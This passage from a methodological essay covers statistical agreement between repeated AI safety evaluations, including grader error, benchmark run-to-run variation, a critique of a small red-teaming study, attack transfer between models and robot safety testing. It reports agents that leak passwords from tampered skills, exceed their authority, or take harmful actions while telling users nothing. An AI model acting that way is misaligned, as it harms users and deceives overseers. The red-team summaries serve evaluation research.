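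Expected positive agreement is roughly the chance that an attack that worked in one run will work in the next, which is the average of *pᵢ*² divided by *p*. In an earlier example, two evaluators each recorded 10 successes in 500 scenarios, but only 5 of these were in the same scenarios. We would expect this result if 20 attacks each work half the time and the other 480 never work. The evaluators could therefore disagree this much without either of them making a mistake.

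A variance can't be negative, so random variation alone should not push kappa far below zero. Chance would be very unlikely to explain the kappa of −0.39 in the worst case of the opening example, and the evaluators would need to look for a difference in their graders or set-ups.

### Adding the grader's errors

Now let both evaluators use imperfect graders, like those in the previous section that catch 90% of successful attacks and recognise 80% of failed ones. A run of scenario *i* then receives the verdict "success" with probability

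0.9*pᵢ* + 0.2(1 − *pᵢ*) = 0.2 + 0.7*pᵢ*

In the second row of the table, attacks that always succeed now receive a "success" verdict 90% of the time, those that never succeed receive one 20% of the time, and the unstable ones receive one 62% of the time. The variance is multiplied by 0.7², which reduces it to 0.075, and the reported ASR is 70.4%. Kappa falls to 0.075 / (0.704 × 0.296) = 0.36, and raw agreement falls to 73%. The two evaluators would disagree on about 27 of 100 scenarios even though they are identical.

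This 0.36 is the product of two kappas: the agent's self-agreement under perfect grading (0.76) and the agreement of two such graders on the same trajectories (0.47). Two evaluators whose original tests agree with a kappa of 0.36 can exchange trajectories to measure the agreement between their graders. If that kappa is 0.47, variation between runs can account for the rest of the disagreement, provided the agent's self-agreement is about 0.76.

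The calculation assumes that a grader's errors are independent between runs, but a grader may misjudge the same scenario the same way each time. Suppose each grader has the same error rates as before but always repeats its errors on a given scenario. An evaluator's self-agreement is then 0.83, higher than with a perfect grader, because consistent mistakes look like stable results. Its agreement with another evaluator whose grader makes different mistakes is still only 0.36. In this case, it would be correct to attribute the gap between 0.83 and 0.36 to the graders.

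### Estimating self-agreement from repeated runs

An evaluator can estimate self-agreement by running every scenario at least twice. If an attack succeeds in *c* of *T* runs, the share of pairs of runs that disagree is 2*c*(*T* − *c*) / [*T*(*T* − 1)]. Let *D* be the average of this share over all scenarios, and *p* the overall success rate. Then

κ = 1 − *D* / [2*p*(1 − *p*)]

This is Fleiss' kappa with runs in place of raters. Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) published enough detail in *AgentLens* to calculate it for a coding agent. They paired each of 16 tasks with two simulated users, one neutral and one rude, and ran a mid-range model, GLM-5.1, five times on each of the 32 combinations. Code checked whether the agent completed the task in each run.

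| Passes in five runs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 15 |
| Pairs of runs that disagree (of 10) | 0 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

On average, two runs disagree on (7 × 0.4 + 9 × 0.6) / 32 = 25.6% of the combinations. The pass rate is 72.5%, so unrelated results would disagree on 39.9%, and kappa is about 0.36. With only 32 combinations, this kappa estimate could easily be off by 0.2.

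The benchmark's main score, which averages the pass rate with five ratings by a language model, varied little over the five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale. Podivilov and colleagues say the variation is concentrated in "a small set of unstable points", but 16 of the 32 combinations passed in some runs and failed in others. They chose the tested model because they expected it to be unsteady, so other models may vary less.

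Researchers also estimate the same quantity under another name, the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, define it as

ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

where σ_b² is the variance between tasks and σ_w² the variance between runs of the same task. For pass-or-fail results, σ_b² is *v* and the two variances add up to *p*(1 − *p*), so the ICC equals the kappa derived above.

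Their estimates tend to be too high when each question has few runs. For GPT-4o with web search on the hardest level of GAIA, a test of general-purpose assistants, the ICC was 0.43 with two runs per question and 0.30 with 64. Their formula uses the variance of the questions' average scores, and some of that variance is due to chance, especially when each average comes from only two runs. The calculation from pairs of runs avoids this bias.

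Agreement between two evaluators should be judged against each evaluator's agreement with itself. If their self-agreements are κ₁ and κ₂ and their success rates are similar, the kappa between them should be at most about √(κ₁κ₂), apart from sampling error. A kappa of 0.33 would be close to the maximum if both had a self-agreement of 0.36, so it would be no sign of a real difference. If both had a self-agreement of 0.76, the same kappa would mean that a scenario's success probability in one evaluator's runs is only weakly related to its success probability in the other's.

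If each evaluator runs every scenario several times, an analyst can also test directly whether the evaluators differ. The analyst pools both evaluators' runs of each scenario, randomly reassigns them to the two evaluators, and measures the disagreement, repeating this several thousand times. If the actual disagreement is larger than 95% of the random ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. With only one run each, the evaluators can't tell a real difference from variation in the agent's behavior, because they don't know how often their own repeated runs would agree.

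### What more runs per scenario gain

Evaluators who run each scenario *T* times can compare success rates instead of single verdicts. If both have self-agreement κ and their scenarios' success probabilities are the same, the expected correlation between the two sets of rates is

*T*κ / [1 + (*T* − 1)κ]

| Runs per scenario | Correlation if κ = 0.76 | Correlation if κ = 0.36 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
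| 5 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| 25 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

Five runs therefore raise the correlation from 0.36 to 0.74 in the example with imperfect graders, but only if the graders' errors are independent between runs. If each grader repeats its own mistakes on a scenario, averaging doesn't remove them, and five runs give a correlation of only about 0.42.

The rule for combining several runs into one verdict affects agreement as well as the ASR. In the same example with independent grader errors, counting a scenario as a success when at least three of five runs are labelled successes gives a kappa of 0.70. Counting it when any run is labelled a success gives 0.27, which is worse than using a single run, because false alarms accumulate. An attack that never works has a 67% chance of at least one false alarm in five runs, so both evaluators count nearly every scenario as a success. The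 any-success rule makes sense for measuring what a persistent attacker could achieve, but it needs a grader that almost never raises false alarms.

Five runs are still few for a claim about a single scenario. If an attack succeeds in all five of one evaluator's runs and none of the other's, Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a p-value of 0.008. With four successes against one, the p-value is 0.21. Showing that a specific attack works better in one set-up will usually require more runs of that scenario.

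Mustahsan and colleagues recommend using a fixed budget to run more tasks fewer times each. In their example, 100 tasks with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks with 40 runs each. This is sound advice for estimating an average. But a developer may need to know which attacks work, and adding scenarios doesn't make the verdicts on existing ones more reliable.

### How much agents vary in capability tests

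Several studies of repeated runs can be used to estimate self-agreement, though most report other statistics. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* ran three models ten times each on the 500 programming problems of SWE-bench Verified, using two agent programs and two temperatures, producing 60,000 trajectories. It reports the share of problems solved at least once in five attempts and the share solved in all five. For the model DeepSWE-preview in one of the programs, these were 52.9% and 15.5%, so 37.4% of problems would have mixed results in five attempts. When results are mixed, either 4 or 6 of the 10 possible pairs of attempts disagree, so two runs must disagree on 15% to 22% of all problems on average.

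The table applies this reasoning to several agents, or uses the ICC where a study reports it. The last two columns are calculated from published results.

| Study and agent | Tasks | Success rate | Two runs disagree on | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*: DeepSWE-preview | 500 | 34% | 15–22% | 0.50–0.67 |
| *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*: Devstral-2 | 500 | 64% | 11–16% | 0.65–0.77 |
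| *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*: Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87 | 19% | 6–8% | 0.73–0.82 |
| Mustahsan and colleagues: GPT-4o with search, hardest GAIA level | 26 | 7% | 9% | 0.30 |
| Mustahsan and colleagues: GPT-5 with search, hardest GAIA level | 26 | 44% | 18% | 0.63 |
| Mustahsan and colleagues: GPT-4o with search, FRAMES | 50 | 64% | 12% | 0.74 |
| Mustahsan and colleagues: GPT-5 with search, FRAMES | 50 | 77% | 18% | 0.50 |

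(FRAMES tests whether a model can combine facts from several documents.)

The results on the hardest GAIA questions show why one statistic is not enough. GPT-5's ICC was about twice GPT-4o's, and Mustahsan and colleagues conclude from this that GPT-5 was far more consistent. But GPT-5's results also changed between runs about twice as often. GPT-4o failed nearly every question every time, and its rare successes mostly did not repeat. Kappa reflects whether rare successes repeat, while the raw rate of change is better for predicting how many verdicts will change.

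The GAIA and FRAMES figures may also include some grading errors. A language model, o4-mini, graded the answers as correct or incorrect, and Mustahsan and colleagues assumed without a formal check that its grading varied little. This assumption can matter, since grading errors halved kappa in the earlier example.

Most of this variation cancels out in overall scores. If two runs disagree on a share *D* of *n* tasks, random variation gives the score a standard deviation of about √(*D* / (2*n*)). With 500 tasks and 20% disagreement, this is 1.4 percentage points. The observed standard deviation for DeepSWE-preview was 1.5 points, even though two of its runs would differ on roughly 75 to 110 problems. Across all configurations in the SWE-bench study, the gap between the best and worst of ten runs was 2.2 to 6.0 points.

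*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* found the same cancellation in 50 long professional tasks, where each result was a pass, a partial success or a failure. Depending on the model, 18% to 46% of the tasks changed class over five runs. But for every model, the average change from the originally recorded scores over all tasks was +0.03 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. Unstable tasks with a recorded pass scored lower on repetition, and those with a recorded failure scored higher. This is partly inevitable, because pass and failure are the highest and lowest classes. In a safety test, the same pattern would mean that some attacks recorded as failed will work the next time someone tries them.

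Sonnet passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five runs, but only 12 of them in all five. Newer models were not always more consistent. On the 50 tasks, Claude Opus 5 changed class on 22% and its successor, Opus 5.5, on 38%. On Terminal-Bench, where agents work in a command line, five recent models switched between pass and fail on 27% to 42% of tasks.

The amount of variation can differ between test campaigns. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* tested Sonnet in two separate campaigns with the same configuration. In the first, 25% of 87 tasks changed class. In the second, which used 50 of those tasks, 46% did. Chance would rarely produce a gap this large. Some unrecorded difference between the campaigns, such as a change in the software that served the model, may have contributed. An evaluator who repeats a test five times in one afternoon could therefore overestimate how closely the results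 will agree with those of a test next month. Spreading the repeats over time would be safer.

Results for a stronger agent look much steadier in *CUA-Speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents that operate a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 90.8% ± 1.8 points over five runs of 50 tasks, and 1.8 points is less than one task. If that figure is a standard deviation and all of it comes from tasks that switch between pass and fail, two runs would disagree on about 3% of tasks, with a kappa of roughly 0.8.

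That estimate is rough, because five runs don't determine a standard deviation precisely and some tasks give partial credit. The high score also limits how much the agent can vary. At a success rate of 90.8%, two runs would disagree on only 17% of tasks even if their results were unrelated. Aggarwal and colleagues also ran every test on identical virtual machines and repeated runs that failed because of the infrastructure, which removes some variation that other evaluators would see. The result suggests that strong agents can be very consistent on tasks they almost always complete, but it doesn't show that the same agent would be as consistent against attacks that sometimes deceive it.

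These are all capability tests, and Mustahsan and colleagues warn that the patterns may differ when someone is trying to subvert the agent. Results could vary less between runs than they do on ordinary tasks if the model consistently detects or consistently misses each attack, or more if many attacks are close to the limit of what it can detect.

### Repeated runs of a safety test

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SkillSafetyBench*, repeated a safety test on the same scenarios. The benchmark has 155 cases in which an agent uses a "skill", a reusable package of instructions and files for a type of task. The user's request is harmless, but an attacker has tampered with the skill or the files around it. In one case, the user asked for a web page with stock charts, the skill presented a file of secret login details as content for the page, and the agent put the password in the page. For each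 case, code checks the files and records that the agent produced for signs of the intended harm.

The team chose 60 cases, ten from each of six risk domains, and ran each case three times with GPT-5.4 in the coding agent Codex. The first run came from the main evaluation, and the other two used the same configuration.

| Successful attacks, by risk domain (10 cases each) | Original run | First repeat | Second repeat |
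|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting misleading context | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Exceeding its authority | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Running compromised software | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Corrupting or leaking output | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Leaving unsafe records or changes behind | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Relying on poisoned knowledge or dependencies | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| All 60 cases | 25 | 25 | 29 |

The average ASR was 43.9%, with a standard deviation of 3.8 points. Jin and colleagues conclude that their overall findings are reasonably robust to random variation. This seems fair for the total, but the domain counts show that individual case outcomes were much less stable.

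The original run and the first repeat, both by the same team, had the same attack success rate, with 25 successful attacks each. However, the number of successes rose by two in the first domain and by four in the fourth, and fell by one, two and three in three others, so at least 12 of the 60 verdicts changed. More may have changed, because two opposite changes within one domain would leave its count the same. Raw agreement between the two runs was therefore at most 80% and kappa at most 0.59, and at most 19 of the 25 successful attacks were the same.

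The two repeats have more similar domain counts, which imply at least four changed verdicts between them. They may really have agreed more closely with each other than with the original run, as would happen if something had changed after the main evaluation, but three runs are too few to tell. Elsewhere the paper reports 23 successes for the same 60 cases and configuration, without explaining how that total relates to the other three.

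Jin and colleagues also divided the 60 cases into 30 categories of two. In 16 categories, the number of successes was the same in all three runs, and in 27 it varied by at most one. If every attack had the same 44% chance of success, the count would still vary by at most one in about 22 categories, because it can only be 0, 1 or 2. But it would be identical in only about five. The 16 identical counts are therefore better evidence of stability, and they show that some attacks work more reliably than others on this agent.

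The grading code always gives the same verdict on the same files, so the differences between runs can't come from an inconsistent language-model judge. But a small change in the agent's output could still change the verdict, because the code looks for specific evidence. When GPT-5.5 judged all 155 cases from the main run of this agent without seeing the code's verdicts, its verdicts differed from the code's on 11. Jin and colleagues attribute some of the disagreements in this check to harmful behaviour in a form the code did not accept. So some of the 12 or more changed verdicts may reflect a difference in wording or format rather than in what the agent did.

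Variation this large makes small improvements hard to confirm. When the team gave the same agent extra safety instructions as a defence, successful attacks fell from 25 to 18. If two runs without any defence disagree on 12 cases, the difference between their totals has a standard deviation of about √12, or 3.5. The fall of seven is twice that, so the defence probably helped, but one run with it and one without are weak evidence of how much. They are even weaker evidence of which attacks it stopped, because some of the attacks that failed under the defence would have failed in another run without it.

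## A published case of equal attack success rates and low agreement

The 72% in the opening example comes from the 2026 study by F41LUR3-F1R57, a project that also calls itself Failure-First. Its two small language models had the same ASR, 72.4%, but received identical verdicts on only 10 of 31 scenarios. The project concluded that the models "fail on different scenarios". Its published counts are too limited to show that, and much larger studies suggest that models share many of their weaknesses.

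### What the project tested

The scenarios are written descriptions of attacks on robots. In one family of attacks, the attacker misinforms the robot about its surroundings, for example by saying that a wet floor is dry. The models were given no images and did not control a robot. They were DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 1.7 billion, both small enough to run on a home computer.

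A language model graded each response by guessing what instruction the response was following and then judging whether that instruction was harmful. The possible grades were full compliance, partial compliance (going along with the request but adding caveats), treating the request as harmless, refusal, and grading error. The attack success rate (ASR) counts full and partial compliance as successes and excludes grading errors.

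The work is self-published. Wedd is the only named author of the project's dataset, *Failure-First Embodied AI Adversarial Scenario Dataset* (2025), and Failure-First's *The Evaluation Paradox* describes the project as having a single operator. The project is unusually open about its mistakes. For example, Failure-First found that its central record listed 17,311 results graded by language models when the database held 10,944. Successive checks had missed the error because they compared the number with earlier documents instead of the database. The project's other figures are therefore worth recalculating where possible.

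The table converts the published percentages for each family into counts. The last column is a calculation from those counts, explained below.

| Attack family | Scenarios | Who graded | DeepSeek: successes / valid verdicts | Qwen: successes / valid verdicts | Fewest possible matches on success or failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False or outdated timing | 3 | Each model itself | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 1 |
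| Gradual pressure on safety rules | 5 | Each model itself | 2 / 4 | 5 / 5 | 2 |
| Words that don't match the action | 5 | Each model itself | 3 / 5 | 3 / 5 | 1 |
| Altered images, described in words | 5 | The other model | 4 / 5 | 3 / 5 | 2 |
| Conflict between image and text | 5 | The other model | 4 / 4 | 3 / 5 | 2 |
| False claims about surroundings | 5 | The other model | 3 / 5 | 3 / 5 | 1 |
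| Misuse of the robot's action settings | 3 | The other model | 2 / 3 | 2 / 2 | 1 |
| All | 31 | | 20 / 28 | 21 / 29 | 10 |

The project's headline figure for DeepSeek is 21 successes out of 29, one success more than the families add up to. The project graded 63 responses, but two models and 31 scenarios make only 62 combinations, so the extra success is probably a duplicate. Without it, DeepSeek's ASR is 71.4% (20 of 28), still nearly equal to Qwen's.

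### What ten matching verdicts can show

F41LUR3-F1R57 gives no chance baseline, but one can be calculated from its verdict counts. DeepSeek's 29 valid verdicts were 5 full compliance, 16 partial compliance and 8 "harmless". Qwen's were 8, 13 and 7, plus one refusal. Unrelated verdicts with these frequencies would match on

(5 × 8 + 16 × 13 + 8 × 7) / 29² = 36.1%

of scenarios. The reported 32% is slightly lower, but its denominator includes scenarios with grading errors. Only 26 or 27 scenarios have valid verdicts for both models, depending on whether the two errors in the timing family fell on the same scenario. Ten matches among these would be 37% or 38%. Removing the duplicate changes the chance figure by less than half a point. Either way, the verdicts match about as often as unrelated ones would, and kappa is close to zero.

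A "match" here probably means exactly the same verdict, so that full compliance by one model and partial compliance by the other counts as disagreement. The 32% could instead be agreement on success or failure, with grading errors counted as disagreement. If both models had valid verdicts on the same 29 scenarios, with 21 successes each, they would share at least 13 successes, and this agreement would be at least 45%. But the errors fell on different scenarios for the two models, and a family-by-family calculation that allows for this gives a minimum of 10 matches, which is the published number. Reaching that minimum would require the least favourable arrangement in every family at once, which would happen by chance only about once in 70 times, so the exact-verdict reading is much more likely.

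If it is correct, the same attacks may have worked on both models more often than the 32% suggests. The models would agree on success or failure in the ten exact matches, plus any scenarios where one complied fully and the other partially. The published counts allow up to nine of those, so agreement would be between 38% and 73%. Unrelated outcomes would agree about 60% of the time. The study can't show whether different attacks worked on the two models, because much of the disagreement may be about whether a success was full or partial.

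The project also had no repeated-run baseline for either model. Even with one, a success-or-failure kappa from so few scenarios would be uncertain by about ±0.4.

In a later blog post, Failure-First gave different figures for the same two models: 43.8% agreement with a kappa of −0.007 for the robot scenarios, and 18.8% with a kappa of −0.089 for "format-lock" attacks, which force the model to answer in a structured format. The 43.8% doesn't fit the original report's sample of 31, where 13 matches would be 41.9% and 14 would be 45.2%. Both percentages would fit a sample of 16 or 32 scenarios.

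The models' low agreement on format-lock attacks is not evidence that they have opposite weaknesses, although the post calls them "anti-correlated", meaning that what works on one tends to fail on the other. A kappa of −0.089 at 18.8% agreement implies a chance agreement of about 25%. With 16 scenarios, that would be four matches by chance, and the models had three. With 32, it would be eight and six. The models therefore had only one or two fewer matches than expected by chance.

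### The graders changed along with the models

Failure-First never had the same grader label both models' responses to a scenario. In four of the seven families each model graded the other, and in the remaining three each graded itself. The data therefore can't separate differences between the models from differences between the graders.

The graders were also poor. Failure-First later checked the Qwen grader on 20 responses with known correct labels, and it was right on 3 (15%). It tended to choose "partial", which made up 58% of its verdicts. The project calls the grader's accuracy worse than random guessing among five categories, which would be right 20% of the time, but 3 out of 20 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 5% to 36%. The DeepSeek grader was right about 70% of the time, also on 20 responses. If the two target models had given identical responses throughout, graders with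 these accuracies and independent errors would both have been right on only about 10% of them, so most matching verdicts would have come from both graders making the same mistake.

The project's reports disagree about whether the 15% applies to the robot scenarios. *The Evaluation Paradox* says that it comes from other classification tasks and that Qwen does better with this grading method. For the robot scenarios, it cites the fact that both ASRs were 72.4%, but equal rates are not evidence of accurate grading. F41LUR3-F1R57 also attributes DeepSeek's larger share of partial verdicts to greater caution. The share could equally reflect how Qwen grades, since Qwen gave "partial" to at least 10 of the 17 DeepSeek responses for which it returned a valid verdict. DeepSeek gave "partial" to at least 8 of 17 when grading Qwen, so the counts don't show which explanation is right. A later audit by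 Failure-First recommended never using this Qwen model as a grader again and acknowledged that no human-labelled standard existed for the full set of verdicts.

A bias towards "partial" can make the ASR too low or too high, depending on whether partial compliance counts as success. In another of the project's tests, where attackers escalated gradually over several turns, the ASR under the Qwen grader was 30% when only full compliance counted and 100% when partial compliance counted too. After regrading, the figures were 65% and 85%.

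The DeepSeek grader labelled 12 of 39 responses to harmless requests as full or partial compliance, a false-alarm rate of 31%. False alarms can only occur on attacks that failed, so at this rate they inflate the 72.4% attack success rate by at most about 12 points. A grader that caught every success and mislabelled 31% of failures would report 72.4% if the true rate were 60%. Failure-First infers that the 72.4% is probably about 30 points too high, which overstates the effect.

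A different grader could have reversed the finding. The project first graded the same responses by searching for keywords, which gave an ASR of 94%. Only four attacks failed across both models, so the models could disagree on at most four scenarios and agreed on success or failure in at least 87%. Failure-First considers the keyword grader unreliable, with good reason, but its grades would have suggested that the models nearly always agree, rather than that they agree no more than expected by chance.

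The project's later reports *The Evaluation Paradox* and Failure-First's *Evaluation Monoculture Risk* describe the 32% as disagreement between two graders about the same responses. This conflicts with the original report, which describes only one language-model verdict per response. The original report lists whether grading noise is the main cause of the disagreement as a question for further work. Re-grading all 62 responses with one good grader would answer much of that question with little effort.

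### Whether attacks transfer between models

The blog post concludes that "red-team findings do not transfer", but the project's own data contradict this. (A red team is a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses.) According to the published verdicts, at least 10 of the 20 attacks that worked on DeepSeek also worked on Qwen. Even if the two models' weaknesses were completely unrelated, about 72% of the attacks that worked on DeepSeek would be expected to work on Qwen. The post's explanation is more cautious than its conclusion. It says that a team that has found attacks on one model can't assume they will work on another, which is sensible advice.

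The transfer rate is the share of successful attacks on one model that also work on another. Like positive agreement, it needs a baseline. Suppose the same attacks succeed 5% of the time on a robust model and 60% of the time on a weak one, and the outcomes on the two models are independent. Then 60% of the attacks that work on the robust model will also work on the weak one, but only 5% will transfer in the opposite direction. A high transfer rate to a weak model is therefore little evidence of a shared weakness.

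*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by the security company Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute, provides better evidence. It describes a competition in which nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents built on 22 models to break their rules in 44 scenarios. Each scenario set a goal, such as getting a shopping agent to buy a gun for a 14-year-old, and participants chose the wording of the attack. Every model failed at least once in every scenario, so the models all had the same outcome for each goal and could differ only in which wordings worked.

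The organisers then took successful attacks on each model and tried them on the others. Attacks designed for many other models worked on weak models, which their general weakness could explain. But attacks found on some robust models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, transferred better than attacks found on other models. If the models' weaknesses were unrelated, it wouldn't matter which model an attack came from, so attacks must differ in strength, and that strength must partly carry over between models. OpenAI's o3 showed the same pattern, but it was added to the competition late, so participants may have used attacks on it that had already worked on other models. Models from the same developer also tended to be vulnerable to the same attacks.

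The organisers also selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models. With one attempt per scenario, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, whereas only about 3% of attempts had succeeded during the competition. These rates are only loosely comparable, because many of the competition attempts came from beginners, and most of the 19 models were tested partly with attacks found on them. But the attacks also worked well on models that were not in the competition, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, so participants could not have tailored their attacks to these models. This is strong evidence that red-team findings can transfer.

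*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that most attacks were highly tailored to one combination of model and scenario, but a significant minority worked widely with small changes. One reusable template succeeded in 58%, 50% and 45% of scenarios on three Gemini models, and in 33% on Command-R and Llama 3.3 70B, which come from other developers.

A later competition, which tested agents that read poisoned emails, files and web pages, also found that some attacks transfer between models and others do not. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections*, collected 8,648 successful attacks on 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final message gave the user no sign of it. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5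 Pro. Some strategies worked across 21 of the 41 scenarios and several model families. The team also released 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen, an open-weight model, but on none of the closed models. These attacks show that some findings are specific to a model, but they were a selected subset, so they can't be used to estimate how many.

Dziemian and colleagues warn that participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for another, which may exaggerate how much transfer occurs naturally. This is a problem for judging whether two models inherently share the same flaws, but less of a problem for a company that wants to know whether attackers could reuse what they learned from its competitor's model, because real attackers adapt their attacks too.

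### Correlated errors between models

Studies of ordinary questions also find that models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answer to questions that both got wrong. On one dataset, covering 349 models, every pair matched more often than the 12.7% expected from random wrong answers. On another, covering 71 models, 97.5% of pairs exceeded the random baseline. Errors were more alike when the models were more accurate or shared characteristics. When two closely related Llama models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 97% of the time.

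If that pattern holds for attacks, results from two models under 2 billion parameters would tend to understate the overlap between stronger models. But it may not hold, because choosing a wrong answer and obeying an attacker are different failures, and developers train models specifically against attacks, often in different ways.

Two models can make similar errors without being similar. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that almost any model is prone to certain wrong answers. Its baseline therefore estimates, for each question, how often two wrong answers from the other models in the study would be the same. The paper also compares every run of one model with every run of the other, so five runs of each give 25 comparisons per question instead of one.

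Suppose a test contains 50 attacks that work on nearly every model and 50 that work on almost none. Any two models will agree on almost every attack, even if they share no particular weakness. To find out whether two models do share one, a researcher has to check whether they agree more than other pairs do on the same attacks.

Overlap also determines how much protection a company gains by using two models together. Suppose an agent acts only if both models approve, and 72% of attacks fool each model. If the same attacks fool both, 72% still get through. If the models' weaknesses are unrelated, 52% do, and with the smallest possible overlap, 44% do. Failing on different scenarios therefore makes this combination safer. F41LUR3-F1R57 suggests the opposite, that combining its models may not add safety because they failed on different scenarios. A combination is less safe than a single model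 if either model can act alone, since 92% of attacks would fool at least one of two models with unrelated weaknesses.

A majority vote helps less when models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Part of that gap probably comes from giving weaker models an equal vote. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote couldn't identify which one. For an agent under attack, a veto avoids that problem because any one model can stop an action by flagging it as suspicious, though it would also block more legitimate work.

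## Comparing outcomes for robots and vision-language-action agents

The models in the previous section only described what a robot would do. When a model controls a real robot arm, two evaluators can give it the same instruction, grade it by the same rule and still record different outcomes because a cup stood a centimetre further to the left. Evaluators of software agents can restore the environment from a file, but a person usually has to rebuild a physical robot's scene after every run, and no two rebuilt scenes are identical.

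### What makes a physical scenario hard to repeat

Small changes in position matter most near the boundary between two outcomes. Suppose a robot arm knocks over a glass whenever the glass stands to the left of a certain line, and each laboratory's placement errors have a standard deviation of 5 mm. If the intended position is 15 mm from the line, two laboratories will almost always record the same outcome. At 5 mm they will agree about 73% of the time, and on the line itself half the time, even if the robot always moves exactly the same way.

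The choice of positions can also change a model's overall score. In *FATE-VLA*, Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026) tested simulated robots on picking up one of seven objects and used earlier results to predict which positions and orientations would cause failures. One model succeeded 64.4% of the time under ordinary sampling and 34.7% of the time when the search targeted likely failures. The task was the same, so two evaluators who both report "picking up objects" may have tested very different scenes.

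A VLA model acts on camera images, which means that a moved camera or a new lamp changes its input even when every object is in place. Some models are much more sensitive to this than others. Hickok (2026), in *SO-101 Bench*, tested models on household tasks with a cheap 3D-printed arm and its simulated copy. In simulated scenes with unfamiliar backgrounds and robot colours, the success rate of one model, LaWAM, was 18%, compared with 39% overall. Another, Galaxea 0.5, scored 57% in both. (The unfamiliar scenes also had different object layouts, so the comparison is rough.)

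Weight and friction affect what happens on contact. The plastic bin in Hickok's laboratory was much lighter than the simulated one, and the real robot often pushed it out of place. Two laboratories that each buy "a plastic bin" could also end up with bins of different weights. Hickok also cites reports of arms whose motors have different zero positions, a misaligned camera, and objects that wore down during testing.

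The person who resets the scene often judges the outcome too. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) warns that human counts of success introduce bias. Conditions can also drift over a day of testing, which Hickok tried to offset by alternating between the four learned policies in blocks. (A policy is the model or program that chooses the robot's actions.)

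### Specifying a starting state and a tolerance

Two laboratories can claim to have run the same scenario only if they can state how much their starting states might have differed. The table lists what they would need to record. The tolerances are illustrative because no common standard covers them.

| Part of the scenario | What to record | Example tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Product or 3D model, size, mass, surface | 5% of mass |
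| Layout | Each object's position and angle relative to the robot's base | 5 mm and 5° |
| Cameras | Lens settings, position, a reference image | 3 pixels |
| Lighting | Brightness of the reference image | 10% |
| Robot | Joint calibration, gripper condition, control software | 2 mm when the gripper touches a marked point |
| Instruction and ending | Exact words, time limit, events that end a run | None |

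The camera and lighting figures are achievable. Hickok compared the overhead view with a reference image before every run. Over 225 runs, the camera moved by at most 2.6 pixels and the brightness changed by at most 7%. To match the layouts, he projected the outlines of the simulated objects into the real camera's view, which showed where each object should go.

A tolerance is narrow enough if moving an object within it doesn't change the outcome. An evaluator can test this by running a scenario ten times with the object at the centre of the permitted area and ten times at each corner. If harm occurs in nine runs at the centre but only two at one corner, the tolerance is too wide, or the corner should count as a separate scenario. With ten runs per position, an evaluator can detect only large differences like this one.

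When some permitted starting positions lead to success and others to failure, a success rate is more informative than a single verdict. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) pairs each real run with 20 simulated runs that start within a 2 cm square around the real starting position, and averages the simulated results. It also uses the same random seed for real and simulated runs, which removes some of the variation in the model's choices.

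The exact instruction is part of the starting state. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) describes a test in which a robot has to carry a cup of water along a path that passes over a bare memory module. But the caption under the paper's photographs gives a different instruction, to pick up the cup and pour its liquid "onto the green circuit board". A laboratory repeating the test would have to choose between an instruction that is dangerous only because of the scene and one that explicitly asks for the damage.

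### Safe and unsafe success and failure

Task success and safety need separate verdicts, because a robot can put a pot on the table after brushing against a person's arm, or drop the pot without touching anyone. Together, the two verdicts give four possible outcomes. Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026) used this scheme in *ForesightSafety-VLA*, which covers 66 simulated scenarios with hazards such as hot surfaces, fragile objects and narrow gaps. They ran 50 episodes, spread over three random seeds, for each scored combination of model, task and setting.

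| Model | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-oft | 42% | 6% | 37% | 15% | 0.18 |
| RDT | 30% | 10% | 34% | 26% | 0.29 |
| DP | 24% | 10% | 34% | 32% | 0.34 |
| ACT | 20% | 12% | 31% | 37% | 0.39 |

These figures show that task success would be a poor measure of safety. For OpenVLA-oft, 42% of runs completed the task safely and 15% were unsafe and failed the task, so the two verdicts match in 57% of runs. Kappa is 0.16, and between 0.15 and 0.17 for the other three models. If one evaluator graded only task success and another looked for violations in the same runs, they would agree only slightly more often than expected by chance.

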